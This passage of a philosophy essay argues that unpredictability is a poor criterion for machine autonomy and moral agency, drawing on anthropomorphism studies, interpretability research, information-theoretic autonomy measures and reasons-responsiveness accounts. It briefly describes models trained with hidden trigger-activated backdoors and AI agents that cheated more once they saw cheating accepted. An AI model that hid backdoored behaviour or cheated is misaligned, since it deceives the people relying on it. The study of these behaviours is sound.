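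The objection applies most directly to Floridi and Sanders, who count a learning email filter as an agent at a level of abstraction that hides its code, but not at one that includes it. It does not apply to Sullins's requirement that nobody be in direct control, because a robot steered by radio is under control even if an observer does not know it. Sullins's other two requirements are more open to the objection, because they depend on whether people need to ascribe intentions and a sense of responsibility to the robot to make sense of what it does. A patient might need to think of a robot nurse this way, while an engineer with the robot's logs might not.

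The objection also does not affect Matthias's argument that nobody can justly blame the makers of a learning machine, because that argument is about the makers' responsibility, which depends on what they could have known. The objection applies only if someone infers from the makers' ignorance that the machine is autonomous or guilty.

A defender could accept the objection and claim only that unpredictability is evidence of agency, since creatures with complicated minds are often hard to predict. But this evidence is weak, because the weather is also hard to predict.

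### Four cases

A pseudorandom number generator turns a starting number, called the seed, into a series of numbers that looks random. A very small one might multiply the previous number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. If the seed is 7, the next six numbers are 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and 5. Suppose a robot answers "yes" whenever the number is 8 or more and "no" otherwise. Its first six answers are no, no, yes, yes, yes and no.

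An engineer who knows the robot's rule and its seed, 7, can write down all its answers in advance. A visitor who knows neither can only guess, at least for a while. Serious random number generators use such large numbers that watching them for years would not reveal the seed. If unpredictability made a machine autonomous, this robot would be autonomous for the visitor but not for the engineer, and it would stop being autonomous for the visitor once the engineer told them the rule and the seed.

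A double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another, has no hidden workings. It follows ordinary laws of mechanics, but when someone releases it from high up, its motion is very hard to predict because small errors in measuring its starting position grow quickly. If the error grows tenfold every second, someone who measures the starting angle to within a thousandth of a degree could be wrong by ten degrees after four seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only three seconds.

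Everyone who tries to predict the pendulum has this problem, though better instruments delay it. Yet nobody thinks the pendulum is a moral agent. Floridi and Sanders would exclude it because it isn't interactive or adaptable, but then its unpredictability contributes nothing to making it an agent. Some limits on prediction might remain even for an observer who knew everything about a machine. The second premise would not apply to a criterion that used only those limits, but the criterion would still need to distinguish agents from pendulums.

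Suppose the company behind the email filter publishes its code at noon. The filter sends a job offer to the junk folder at 11:55 and a letter from a hospital at 12:05. Floridi and Sanders need not claim that the filter stopped being an agent at noon. On their view, it was an agent at one level and not at the other all along, and publication only affects which level suits its users. But whether the filter did wrong with the hospital letter is a question about the filter, and it would be odd if the answer depended on whether its users can now read the code.

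An employer might leave a cashier alone with an open till for twenty years, rightly certain that she will not steal. The cashier is a moral agent if anyone is, and the employer can predict what she will do because she is honest. A defender of the criterion might reply that the employer predicts her behavior from her character, whereas the criterion concerns prediction from a program. But if neuroscientists learned to predict from the state of her brain that she would not steal, they would have discovered how her honesty works, and she would still deserve credit for it.

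Some philosophers would disagree, because they think nobody is responsible for a choice that earlier causes determine. But their objection would have applied even before the neuroscientists found out that her brain determines her choice.

### Ranking levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders (2004) expected the charge of relativism and discuss it in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* while distinguishing their method from talk of conceptual schemes, the frameworks through which people are sometimes said to see the world. They answer that stating one's level of abstraction permits pluralism without making every view acceptable. People can compare levels and rank them by how well they serve a purpose. Floridi's example criteria include informativeness, coherence, elegance, explanatory power and consistency with the data. People can also directly compare two analyses made at the same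 level.

This is a good answer to the complaint that any verdict is as good as any other. They could add that speed is relative but not a matter of opinion. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, and both descriptions are correct.

But the comparison with speed fails in an important way. Opening Menace's matchboxes seems to correct an earlier impression, since on Floridi and Sanders's own account it reveals that a rule that appeared to change was fixed. The view from the platform does not show that the passenger was mistaken about being at rest in the carriage.

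Ranking the levels by informativeness favours the one that includes the code, because someone at that level can see everything the user sees and more. Ranking them by explanatory power favours the same level, since the code can show why the hospital letter went to the junk folder, while the user may know only that the filter's behaviour has changed. The two levels are equally consistent with the data. Elegance might favour hiding the code, because "it has learned that she ignores newsletters" is much shorter than several thousand lines of software. The short description is also better for a user who only wants to know whether to check the junk folder.

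Some ways of ranking descriptions of a machine favour those that leave out its code, but mainly because they are more convenient. Convenience does not seem relevant to whether a machine did wrong. A judge would not prefer an account of a killing that left out the defendant's letters just because it was shorter. A programmer who has read every line of an email filter's code can still say that the filter has learned to treat newsletters as junk. If that description captures something important about agency, it does so whether or not anyone can see the code.

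In another of Floridi and Sanders's examples, SmartPaint, an observer who keeps learning about the paint would have to change their verdict on its agency twice. The paint changes its electrical properties when the structure beneath it vibrates in ways that may lead to fractures. If the observer records only the electrical properties, the paint seems autonomous but is not interactive or adaptable, so it isn't an agent. If the observer also records the vibrations, it counts as an agent. If the observer then adds a model of how the paint works, each change follows directly from the vibrations, and the paint no longer counts as an agent.

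Always preferring the most informative level of abstraction would settle the matter, but people might then not count as agents. In a complete description of a human brain, learning too might be only a series of state changes under fixed physical laws. At that level, people would lack the adaptability that Floridi and Sanders require of agents. Floridi and Sanders could fairly use this as a reason not to always prefer the most detailed level, but it is also a reason to doubt that adaptability, as they define it, is what makes people moral agents.

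*Levels of Abstraction and Morality* goes further and argues that no level of abstraction is natural, and that the level at which Floridi and Sanders judge the two hospital agents, H and W, is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality. If this is right, any ranking of levels has to depend on somebody's purpose, and Floridi and Sanders would need a purpose for which it is better to judge wrongdoing with less evidence. Fairness might occasionally be such a purpose, as when courts exclude gossip about a defendant's past. But courts exclude gossip because it misleads people, and the filter's code does not mislead anyone about how the filter works.

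### Experiments on people who watch machines

David Hume suggested in 1757 that people see thought and passion in unknown powers because they are ignorant of causes. In *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, Waytz (2013) credits him with an insight that psychologists did not test for another 250 years, but thinks Hume exaggerated how readily people do this.

In *Making sense by making sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) tested whether people attribute more of a mind to machines they find unpredictable. The blog post *Object Thinking* (2012) summarises the paper's six experiments. In one, people asked a robot yes-or-no questions, and it answered yes and no equally often, mostly yes, or mostly no, depending on their randomly assigned group. Participants then rated the robot from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely") on having free will, intentions, consciousness, desires and beliefs,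 and on expressing emotions. Those whose robot answered yes and no equally often found it less predictable and credited it with more of a mind.

The number generator with the seed 7 would have worked for that robot, since half of its sixteen possible numbers produce a "yes". Nothing about the generator suggests that it has more free will than a machine that always outputs "no".

The robots in that experiment behaved differently, but in another, participants read about gadgets whose functions were the same for everyone. Only the descriptions varied, making each gadget seem either within or outside the user's control. People were more inclined to say that a gadget had a mind of its own when they thought they had little control over it. In a version with brain scans, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area that is active when people think about other minds, responded more to the unpredictable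 gadgets. This is evidence, as the researchers thought, that participants were not just speaking metaphorically, but it is not evidence that the gadgets had minds.

Paying observers had a similar effect. Two groups watched videos of a robot starting a task and predicted what it would do next. Only one group received a dollar for each correct prediction, and that group rated the robot as more humanlike than the other did. The robot and its behaviour were the same for both groups, and only the observers' interest in predicting it differed.

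In the last of the six experiments, participants described some of four things (a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes) in human terms and the others objectively. They felt better able to understand and predict the things they had described in human terms. So people may credit a machine with a mind because it surprises them, and then find it less surprising. If autonomy were unpredictability, the machine would become less autonomous as people became more convinced that it had a mind.

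Other experiments also varied the observer's situation. Waytz describes one in which an electromagnet moved some marbles. Participants who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, but those who did not control it were significantly more likely to do so. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports that, among 178 people, the lonelier ones were more likely to attribute human traits to gadgets, as earlier research had found with traits such as free will and gadgets such as an alarm clock that moves away from the sleeper. Reminding people of a close, supportive relationship weakened this tendency, though it presumably did not change the gadgets.

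The experiments show that observers can become more inclined to see a mind in a machine for reasons unrelated to whether it has one, so their impressions are poor evidence of a mind. None of this shows that machines lack minds. People also explain surprising behaviour in other people by attributing intentions to them, and they are often right.

Someone can think that a machine has a mind without blaming it. In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour, in a two-by-two experiment. When the robot was more autonomous, participants gave more credit and blame to it and less to themselves and other participants. When it explained itself, they blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot any less.

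If people blame robots because they cannot explain what the robots do, the explanations should have reduced the participants' blame, but they did not. The participants may instead have been responding to how much the robot did without human direction, which is closer to Sullins's criterion. One small experiment cannot establish this, and the participants might have found the explanations unsatisfactory.

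Describing a robot as autonomous can be enough to shift blame to it. NC State University reports a study in which participants usually blamed a robot for an error when told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. One of the researchers, Gillan, wondered whether employers would want robots that could take the blame, since this would make it harder to hold human employees accountable.

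Such descriptions can also be false. The University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012) reports an experiment with a humanoid robot called Robovie, which miscounted the items participants had found in a scavenger hunt and so denied them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with it, some accused it of lying or cheating, and 65% later said it was at least partly to blame. But Robovie was a telerobot controlled by a researcher in another room, so the participants were blaming it for somebody else's decision.

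Mark Coeckelbergh would reject the objection's third premise, at least for one kind of moral agency. In *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* (2009), he points out that people never see directly into one another's minds. They blame each other based on how others appear, and so do courts. He argues that people may therefore ascribe "virtual" moral agency and responsibility to robots to the extent that the robots appear similar to humans. Any blame or punishment that follows should also be virtual.

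Coeckelbergh is right that the evidence is always outward, but outward evidence can improve. If one of Robovie's accusers had found the researcher at the controls, she would surely have stopped blaming the robot, even though it would have looked and sounded the same as before. Coeckelbergh allows that some perceptions are more adequate than others, and her new perception would be more adequate because it included more of what was really happening. That is difficult to explain in terms of appearances alone. He could reply that the researcher at the controls is just another appearance, but then appearances include everything anyone could ever find out, including the code.

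### Reading a neural network

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside neural networks, is a real example of observers learning more about a machine that stays the same. Matthias held in 2004 that nobody could look at the information stored in a network, and that people could only test what it had learned. For a long time the research gave him some support. Neural networks are made of neurons, small units that do simple arithmetic on the numbers they receive. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons, though the obvious parts to study, were not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. In the image-recognition network Inception v1, for example, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

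In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that researchers had misread much of this evidence. The *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. About 7% have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

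Part of that difference comes from the networks themselves, since Cammarata thinks newer designs are easier to interpret. The cat-and-car neuron is a clearer example for the philosophical question, because only the researchers' understanding of it changed.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar view of neurons by a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron makes the same contribution in two contexts that have little in common. It helps a model produce the word "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of John's Gospel. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, though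 most of these represented concepts related to the fact.

Suppose a company stores a finished network on a disk in January and does not alter it. By December, the company's researchers can say what most of the neurons do and can predict the network's behaviour somewhat better. If autonomy were unpredictability, the network would have become less autonomous over the year without changing, and it would regain some autonomy if the company lost the researchers and their notes.

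The example doesn't require anyone to understand the whole network, and understanding neurons falls far short of that. According to the *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's post is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the original hopes for interpretability research was to anticipate problematic behaviour. Someone might know what every neuron does on familiar text and still fail to anticipate how thousands of them will combine in an unfamiliar situation.

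A larger model's reasoning is harder to follow. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons as sparse, meaning that only a few matter much at any moment. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token (roughly, each word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons because it has so many more in total. A person trying to follow its reasoning would have far more to keep track of, and how much she could follow would depend on her memory, her patience and her software.

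A defender of the criterion might say that the company's network lost no autonomy during the year, and that the researchers merely discovered it had less than they thought. This is sensible, but it abandons the original idea, because it implies that the network had a certain amount of autonomy in January whether or not anyone could predict its behavior. Autonomy must then be something other than unpredictability to those researchers.

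Interpretability has already helped people discover behaviour that a model's users would not expect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models that researchers had deliberately trained to have hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which make a model behave differently when the input contains a certain trigger. Comparing the neurons of a retrained model with those of the original helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. A backdoor is much like the secret seed of a number generator, because a user who types the trigger unknowingly sees the model act out of character for no apparent reason, while an auditor who has found the trigger can predict the change.

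How much people can learn by inspecting a network affects its makers' responsibility. If the courier firm could have run an inexpensive check and found that its delivery robot had learned to cut corners, the firm would have a worse excuse for the woman's broken wrist than it would have had in 2004, when no such check existed, even if the robot were the same.

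## Measures of autonomy that do not depend on who is watching

If autonomy is a real capacity of a machine, inspecting the machine should not remove it. Researchers have looked for such a capacity in processes whose results nobody can work out without going through every step, in how much a system determines its own next state, as measured statistically, and in the ability to act differently when there is good reason to.

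### Decisions without a shortcut

One can multiply a whole number by ten by adding a zero to the end, without working through the multiplication. Some processes seem to have no such shortcut, and even someone with the complete program has to run it to learn the result. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) argues that making a decision is one of these processes. Lloyd thinks this explains why people feel free even if everything they do has earlier causes.

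Lloyd's argument is about "deciders", which take in a question and answer yes or no in a way that a computer could in principle simulate. He sets a time limit and counts a failure to answer within it as a no. For example, a dog that has not decided to flee by then must fight.

Suppose that someone has a program that can predict any decider's answer to any question within the same time limit. Write f(d, k) for its prediction of decider d's answer to question k. One could use this program to build a contrary decider, g. When g receives the description of a decider, k, it works out how that decider would answer if given its own description, and then gives the opposite answer:

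g(k) = NOT f(k, k)

If g receives its own description, it answers NOT f(g, g), the opposite of what f predicts, so f is wrong about g. Therefore, no program can predict every decider within the time the deciders themselves have. An extension of Turing's work on the halting problem gives a stronger result when there is no time limit: no program can work out, for every decider, whether it will ever reach a decision.

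These are theorems, so they hold whoever is watching. But they show only that no method works quickly for all deciders, and many deciders are easy to predict. A program that counts to a billion and then answers yes takes a while to run, yet anyone who reads it knows the answer at once. Lloyd goes too far when he concludes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. His own behavior is a counterexample. At lunch in a Santa Fe restaurant, he used to study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, but his wife always knew that he would order the half plate of chile rellenos.

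The theorems also concern the number of steps in a computation, not how long those steps take. If the courier firm ran a copy of the robot's program on a faster computer, with the same inputs, it could learn which way the robot would turn before the robot turned.

*Free agency and determinism* (2021) looks for a property, "computational sourcehood", that does not depend on speed. Roughly, an agent is the source of its actions if any successful prediction of them has to include an almost exact copy of whatever in the agent matters. This would exclude the counting program, since the single word "yes" can replace it. Computational sourcehood is hard to define precisely because one has to decide what counts as an almost exact copy.

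A system can be unpredictable in principle without having anything like a mind. Rule 110 is a row of black or white cells that all update at once. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Otherwise the cells stay as they are. Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting pattern, this row can carry out any computation a computer can. Lloyd's limits therefore apply to it, and no general method can predict the outcome of every starting pattern.

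Lloyd's test has four questions for a decider to ask itself. Is it a decider? Could a computer simulate its decision process? Can it at least partly simulate its own behaviour and that of other deciders? Can it predict its own decisions? A decider that truthfully answers yes to the first three and no to the last will probably believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it has only two internal states and cannot simulate anything. A smartphone's operating system, which must allocate memory to itself and to other programs, seems to Lloyd to meet all the criteria, provided it can get more memory when needed. But a long enough row of Rule 110 cells could run the same operating system.

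Lloyd's claim is mainly about when a decider will think itself free, and he says that passing the test does not require consciousness. If the test were used for moral agency, Rule 110, a row of coloured cells, would pass, and being reliably honest would not count towards passing. *Free will as structured unpredictability* defines free will as choice "beyond deterministic prediction", but adds that the choices must be meaningful in ethical, cultural or creative terms. This added condition presumably excludes Rule 110, and would do so even without the requirement about prediction.

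### Four one-bit machines

A coin toss is also unpredictable, but Lloyd points out that people usually toss a coin when they cannot decide themselves. In a 2008 paper, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure that separates this sort of randomness from autonomy. By this measure, a system is autonomous to the extent that its environment does not determine its next state but its own present state does.

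The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. The general formula is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Let E be a machine's input from its environment, S its present state and S′ its next state. H(S′ | E) is the uncertainty about the next state that remains when one knows the input. The machine's self-determination is the part of this uncertainty that disappears when one also knows its present state:

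I(S′; S | E) = H(S′ | E) − H(S′ | S, E)

Ay and colleagues use the environment's whole history, while Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent’s Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, use only its current state, as in the formula above.

Consider four machines that can each store a single 0 or 1. Each machine's starting state and input are random, with both values equally likely.

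| Machine | Uncertainty, H(S′ given E) | Self-determination, I(S′; S given E) | I(S′; S), ignoring the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flips its last state | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Adds its input to its state without carrying | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The copier's input determines its next state. The coin-tosser's next state is uncertain, and knowing its present state doesn't help predict it. The flipper ignores its input and alternates between 0 and 1, so its present state determines its next one. The adding machine adds its input to its present state and drops the carry, so 1 plus 1 gives 0. An input of 0 therefore keeps the state the same, and an input of 1 changes it. Its input alone leaves the next state uncertain, but its input and present state together determine it.

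Unlike unpredictability alone, the measure therefore distinguishes noise from self-determination. But the flipper, which has the highest score a one-bit machine can get, is in effect a blinking lamp. Machines with more states can score higher. A clock that counts the 86,400 seconds of the day and ignores its surroundings scores about 16.4 bits, because each second determines the next, but nobody thinks a clock is a better candidate for blame than a lamp.

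The last column leaves the environment out of the calculation, as Ay and colleagues recommend for systems that fully control their environment. The adding machine scores zero on this version because its state alone does not determine what it will do next. Most robots fall between these cases. For example, the delivery robot responds to pedestrians, and they also step out of its way.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth proposed a related measure, G-autonomy, in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* (2010). It compares two statistical predictions of a variable, such as a robot's speed. One uses only the past of its surroundings, and the other also uses the variable's own past:

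G-autonomy = ln(error variance without its own past / error variance with it)

Suppose predictions of the delivery robot's speed from traffic and weather have an error variance of 4, and adding its earlier speeds reduces this to 1. Its G-autonomy is the natural log of the ratio of these variances, ln 4, or about 1.39. If its earlier speeds did not improve the predictions, the ratio would be 1 and its G-autonomy would be zero.

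Seth's measure is practical because it needs only a record of the robot and its surroundings, but in its usual form it relies on linear models, which predict by adding up weighted influences. A linear model predicts the adding machine's next state no better with the machine's past than without it, because a state of 1 leads to 1 or 0 depending on the input. The machine's G-autonomy is therefore zero, although its self-determination is one bit. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010) suggested a reformulation of the measure as part of a method for handling several variables together.

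### Where the machine ends and its environment begins

These measures require someone to decide what belongs to the machine, as with the robot that answers yes or no according to a number generator with sixteen possible numbers. If the stored number is part of the robot's state, the robot's self-determination is four bits over a full cycle. If the generator is part of the environment, the robot only responds to an input, and its self-determination is zero. If an observer records the answers without knowing about the generator, the measured self-determination is about 0.05 bits, and nearly all the variation in the answers looks like noise.

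A defender could set the robot's boundary in advance by counting everything inside its casing as part of the robot, so that everyone would get the same result from the same data. But a company could then move the generator to a server across town, and the robot would lose all four bits while giving exactly the same answers.

Ay and colleagues recognise the problem and connect it with the question of who or what is responsible for an observed effect. One of their test cases is the glider, a small pattern that travels across the grid of cells in the Game of Life, a computer simulation. The glider consists of different cells as it moves, so no fixed group of cells is the glider.

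The results also depend on which behaviour researchers record. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, notes that statistics from an agent's observed activity vary with its task and are "not intrinsic properties of the agent itself". Suppose a machine always stays in its current state, and its owner always starts it at 0. A year's records contain only zeros, so its measured self-determination is zero. If an engineer instead sets it to 0 half the time and to 1 half the time, researchers can see that its current state fully determines its next one, and it scores one bit.

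Albantakis describes versions of the measures that use such interventions. These versions are closer to measuring a real capacity because they show what the machine would do in states it has never been in. However, interventions do not change the clock's score of 16.4 bits.

Albantakis also discusses integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness. It would make a system's boundary less arbitrary by drawing it around the group of parts with the highest value. But the value is zero for any network without loops, where signals travel in only one direction, and her simulations of evolution can produce networks with and without loops that succeed at the same task. Two robots might therefore treat pedestrians identically in every test, yet only the one with loops would count as a unified system. People who think moral agency requires consciousness might accept this, but others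 would ask why the wiring should matter if both robots can weigh the same considerations.

Ingel and colleagues applied the simpler measures to learning agents. One agent moved around a grid of 25 squares and received a reward for reaching food in the corners and a small penalty for each move. Another had to memorise and repeat a sequence of actions. As the agents trained, some components of the measures correlated strongly with their rewards and with how they behaved when the researchers disturbed their observations. This could help an engineer who wants the delivery robot to keep going when mud covers its camera, although a robot moving from memory could also run into someone who was not there yesterday.

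### Acting differently for a reason

The measures so far do not cover what the machine is responding to. People excuse a sleepwalker because he could not have taken reasons such as someone's safety into account, even if his movements came entirely from within. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza based their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control* on the ability to respond to reasons.

They consider the mechanism that led to an action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving, and ask what it would have led the person to do given different reasons. One could require that the mechanism always lead to a different action when there is sufficient reason for one, but that would excuse a student who stays at a party when she knows she should go home and study. Requiring it to do so in at least one possible situation is too weak, because a driver who would stop at a red light only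 if the car behind him were yellow would meet that requirement.

Fischer and Ravizza therefore require moderate responsiveness. The mechanism must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. A courier who saw a £100 fine as a reason not to speed, but not a £200 fine, would not really understand fines. The mechanism must also be able to act on the reasons it recognises, but it is enough that it would do so in one possible situation. They argue that a mechanism that can react to one good reason can react to any.

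This last claim is doubtful. Mele's counterexample is a man with severe agoraphobia who would leave his house if it were on fire but cannot bring himself to go to his daughter's wedding next door. It seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could say that the fire would set off a different mechanism, such as panic, but they would need a way to tell when one mechanism has replaced another.

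They also require that the mechanism be the agent's own. Whether it is depends partly on how the agent came to see itself, so this requirement raises objections to designed machines based on their history.

A robot can be responsive to its surroundings and still be completely predictable. An engineer may know for certain that a robot will take a corner at 2 km/h if it detects footsteps and at 6 km/h if it doesn't. The robot still adjusts its speed according to whether someone might be there.

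### Testing a robot by changing its reasons

Robots are in one way easier to test than people, because testers can run identical copies of a robot's software in different situations. They cannot return a human courier to the moment before he reached a corner and change one detail. To investigate an accident, they would have to copy the robot's software as it was at the time, since a robot that had kept learning might respond differently.

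Testers could start by changing things that ought to affect a delivery robot's behaviour. The robot should slow down more when a child is nearby than when the street is empty, and saving a minute should not outweigh a serious risk to her. If it is carrying insulin to someone in danger, it might reasonably accept a little more risk of scratching a parked car, but not of breaking someone's wrist. Irrelevant changes, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, should not affect what it does.

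A robot might still pass such tests by luck. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, distinguish behaviour governed by reasons from behaviour that merely conforms to them. A robot that had learned to slow down for high-visibility jackets would usually do the right thing near a building site. To find out whether it was responding to people or to jackets, testers could hang a jacket on a fence and send an adult past in a dark coat. They could also give it a reason it had never encountered in training, for example by having a resident tell it that the paving beyond the gate is loose.

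Another test would change what an authority tells the robot while keeping the moral reasons the same. Gudmunsen argues that a machine could respond adequately to moral reasons and still not be responsible, because it relied on someone else's moral judgment. If the robot speeds up beside children because a supervisor's message says that children don't matter, it was probably following the supervisor all along. People also defer to others, as when a patient trusts her doctor, but most would reject advice that bad.

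Behaviour alone may not be enough evidence, because engineers who knew the tests in advance could store the right response to each one, and the robot would pass without weighing anything. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that judging whether an AI system is an agent requires looking at its architecture as well as its behaviour. For the robot, this might mean checking whether the same internal representation of a person affects its speed in many situations, including ones the engineers did not anticipate.

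Vaid's experiments are a partial test of this kind. Far more AI agents cheated after seeing the system accept a teammate's cheating. What they saw made cheating more likely to succeed but no more acceptable. Their behaviour responded to some reasons, but apparently not enough to the reasons against cheating.

Whether a robot would slow down for a child does not depend on who is asking. Testers might disagree about whether insulin justifies a small risk to a parked car, but they could have the same moral disagreement about a human driver. Deciding what counts as the same mechanism is harder. If a software update makes the robot stop for dogs, one tester might say the robot has improved and another that it now has a different mechanism. The answer affects how to judge what the robot did before the update, and Fischer and Ravizza give no general method for settling the question.

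Kasirzadeh and McGeer think the answer depends partly on whether a system learns. In their view, the abilities of a traditional rule-based program are like the fragility of glass, because the program does not develop them through practice. Systems that learn by trial and error come closer to human skills, and it is an open question whether future ones could respond to reasons. This view seems to confuse acquiring an ability with having it. A woman who lost the capacity to form new memories could still see that a child was in danger and stop her car. Similarly, a robot whose software no longer changes might still respond to reasons.

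They also say that a system that understood reasons for acting would be responsible in a basic sense, but not yet morally responsible. A chess player might see why a move failed and correct her play without understanding why cheating is wrong. Moral agency requires responding to moral reasons in particular, and Himma likewise requires moral understanding.

### Do current AI systems have free will?

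List (2024) argues in *Can AI systems have free will?* that some AI systems may count as having free will. He asks whether a system is an intentional agent, whether it sometimes has alternative courses of action, and whether its beliefs and goals make the difference to what it does. An intentional agent pursues goals based on something like beliefs and desires. If we best explain a system's behaviour by treating it as meeting all three conditions, we have good reason to think it meets them.

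List argues that this doesn't make free will depend on the observer again, because a good explanation can be evidence of a real capacity without being the capacity itself. A driving licence, for example, is evidence that someone can drive, but it isn't the ability to drive.

His condition about beliefs and goals is the easiest to test. List's intention to vote yes in a committee makes the difference to his arm going up if he would not have raised it without that intention, and would have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances. Engineers could run a similar test on the delivery robot by removing its goal of saving time and checking whether it still cut corners. The result would not depend on how human the robot seemed to them.

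The condition about alternatives is harder to meet, because a robot's program may allow only one next step. List answers that whether the robot has alternatives depends on the level at which it is described. The exact state of its memory might determine that it will turn left. But the description "it is at a junction and wants to save time" fits many exact states, some leading to a left turn and others to a right, so both turns are possible at that level.

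A double pendulum also has more than one possible future if one describes it only as "swinging high". List can reply that a pendulum is not an agent, so these possibilities are not choices. That seems right, but then leaving out detail does not explain what makes an alternative a choice. Responsiveness to reasons explains it better, since a robot that would turn right if someone blocked the left-hand path has an ability the pendulum lacks.

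List argues that a thermostat or a chess computer lacks free will because treating it as a mechanism explains its behavior at least as well as treating it as an agent. For chess, the mechanistic explanation he suggests is a rule that assigns a next move to each position. But there are far more positions than anyone could write down, and "it moved the bishop to protect the queen" is usually a much better explanation. His account may therefore imply that more machines have free will than he wants.

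He adds that an AI system might qualify if it were so complex that people could not practically explain it without referring to beliefs and goals. But whether they can depends on what they know, and interpretability research may add to that knowledge. He would do better to rely on another of his arguments, that explanations in terms of goals can be better even when detailed ones are available. A complete account of a voter's neurons might not explain why she would have voted the same way if slightly different neurons had fired.

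*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticises List for allowing free will without conscious experience. It proposes crediting machines with "functional autonomy" instead, and cites studies in which people ascribed free will to robots only if they assumed that the robots were conscious. These studies show how people use the term "free will", but people also tend to see more of a mind in machines that surprise them. The objection needs a reason to think that a machine without experiences could not respond to reasons, or that responding to reasons is not enough for free will. List treats consciousness as a separate question, and says that free will is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Many animals may have free will without being capable of moral thought.

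In a 2025 study, the Finnish philosopher and psychologist Frank Martela applied conditions like List's to AI agents based on language models. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary killer drone with the cognitive functions of present-day drones. He concluded that both meet the conditions, and that people can understand and predict the latest AI agents only by assuming they have free will.

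Voyager is the better evidence because it is an actual system. It proposes its own next tasks based on what it has and where it is, and writes programs to carry them out. In a desert, for example, it may collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. This is a fair example of responding to practical reasons. To test whether it also responds to moral reasons, researchers could make the walls of a house the nearest source of wood and vary whether another player lived there.

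Spitenik is an imaginary drone, so it can show what Martela's conditions imply, but not that any real drone meets them. Martela also suggests that moral responsibility may move from AI developers to the AI, while granting that free will is not sufficient for such responsibility and that AI has no moral compass unless someone programs one. Suppose Spitenik changes course to avoid a storm, saves fuel for the return flight and picks the target it can reach soonest, but would fire in the same way if the target were a school. It would have goals, alternatives and control over its movements, but the children's lives would make no difference to what it did. Its developers could have foreseen that, and they would have no good reason to pass the blame to the drone.
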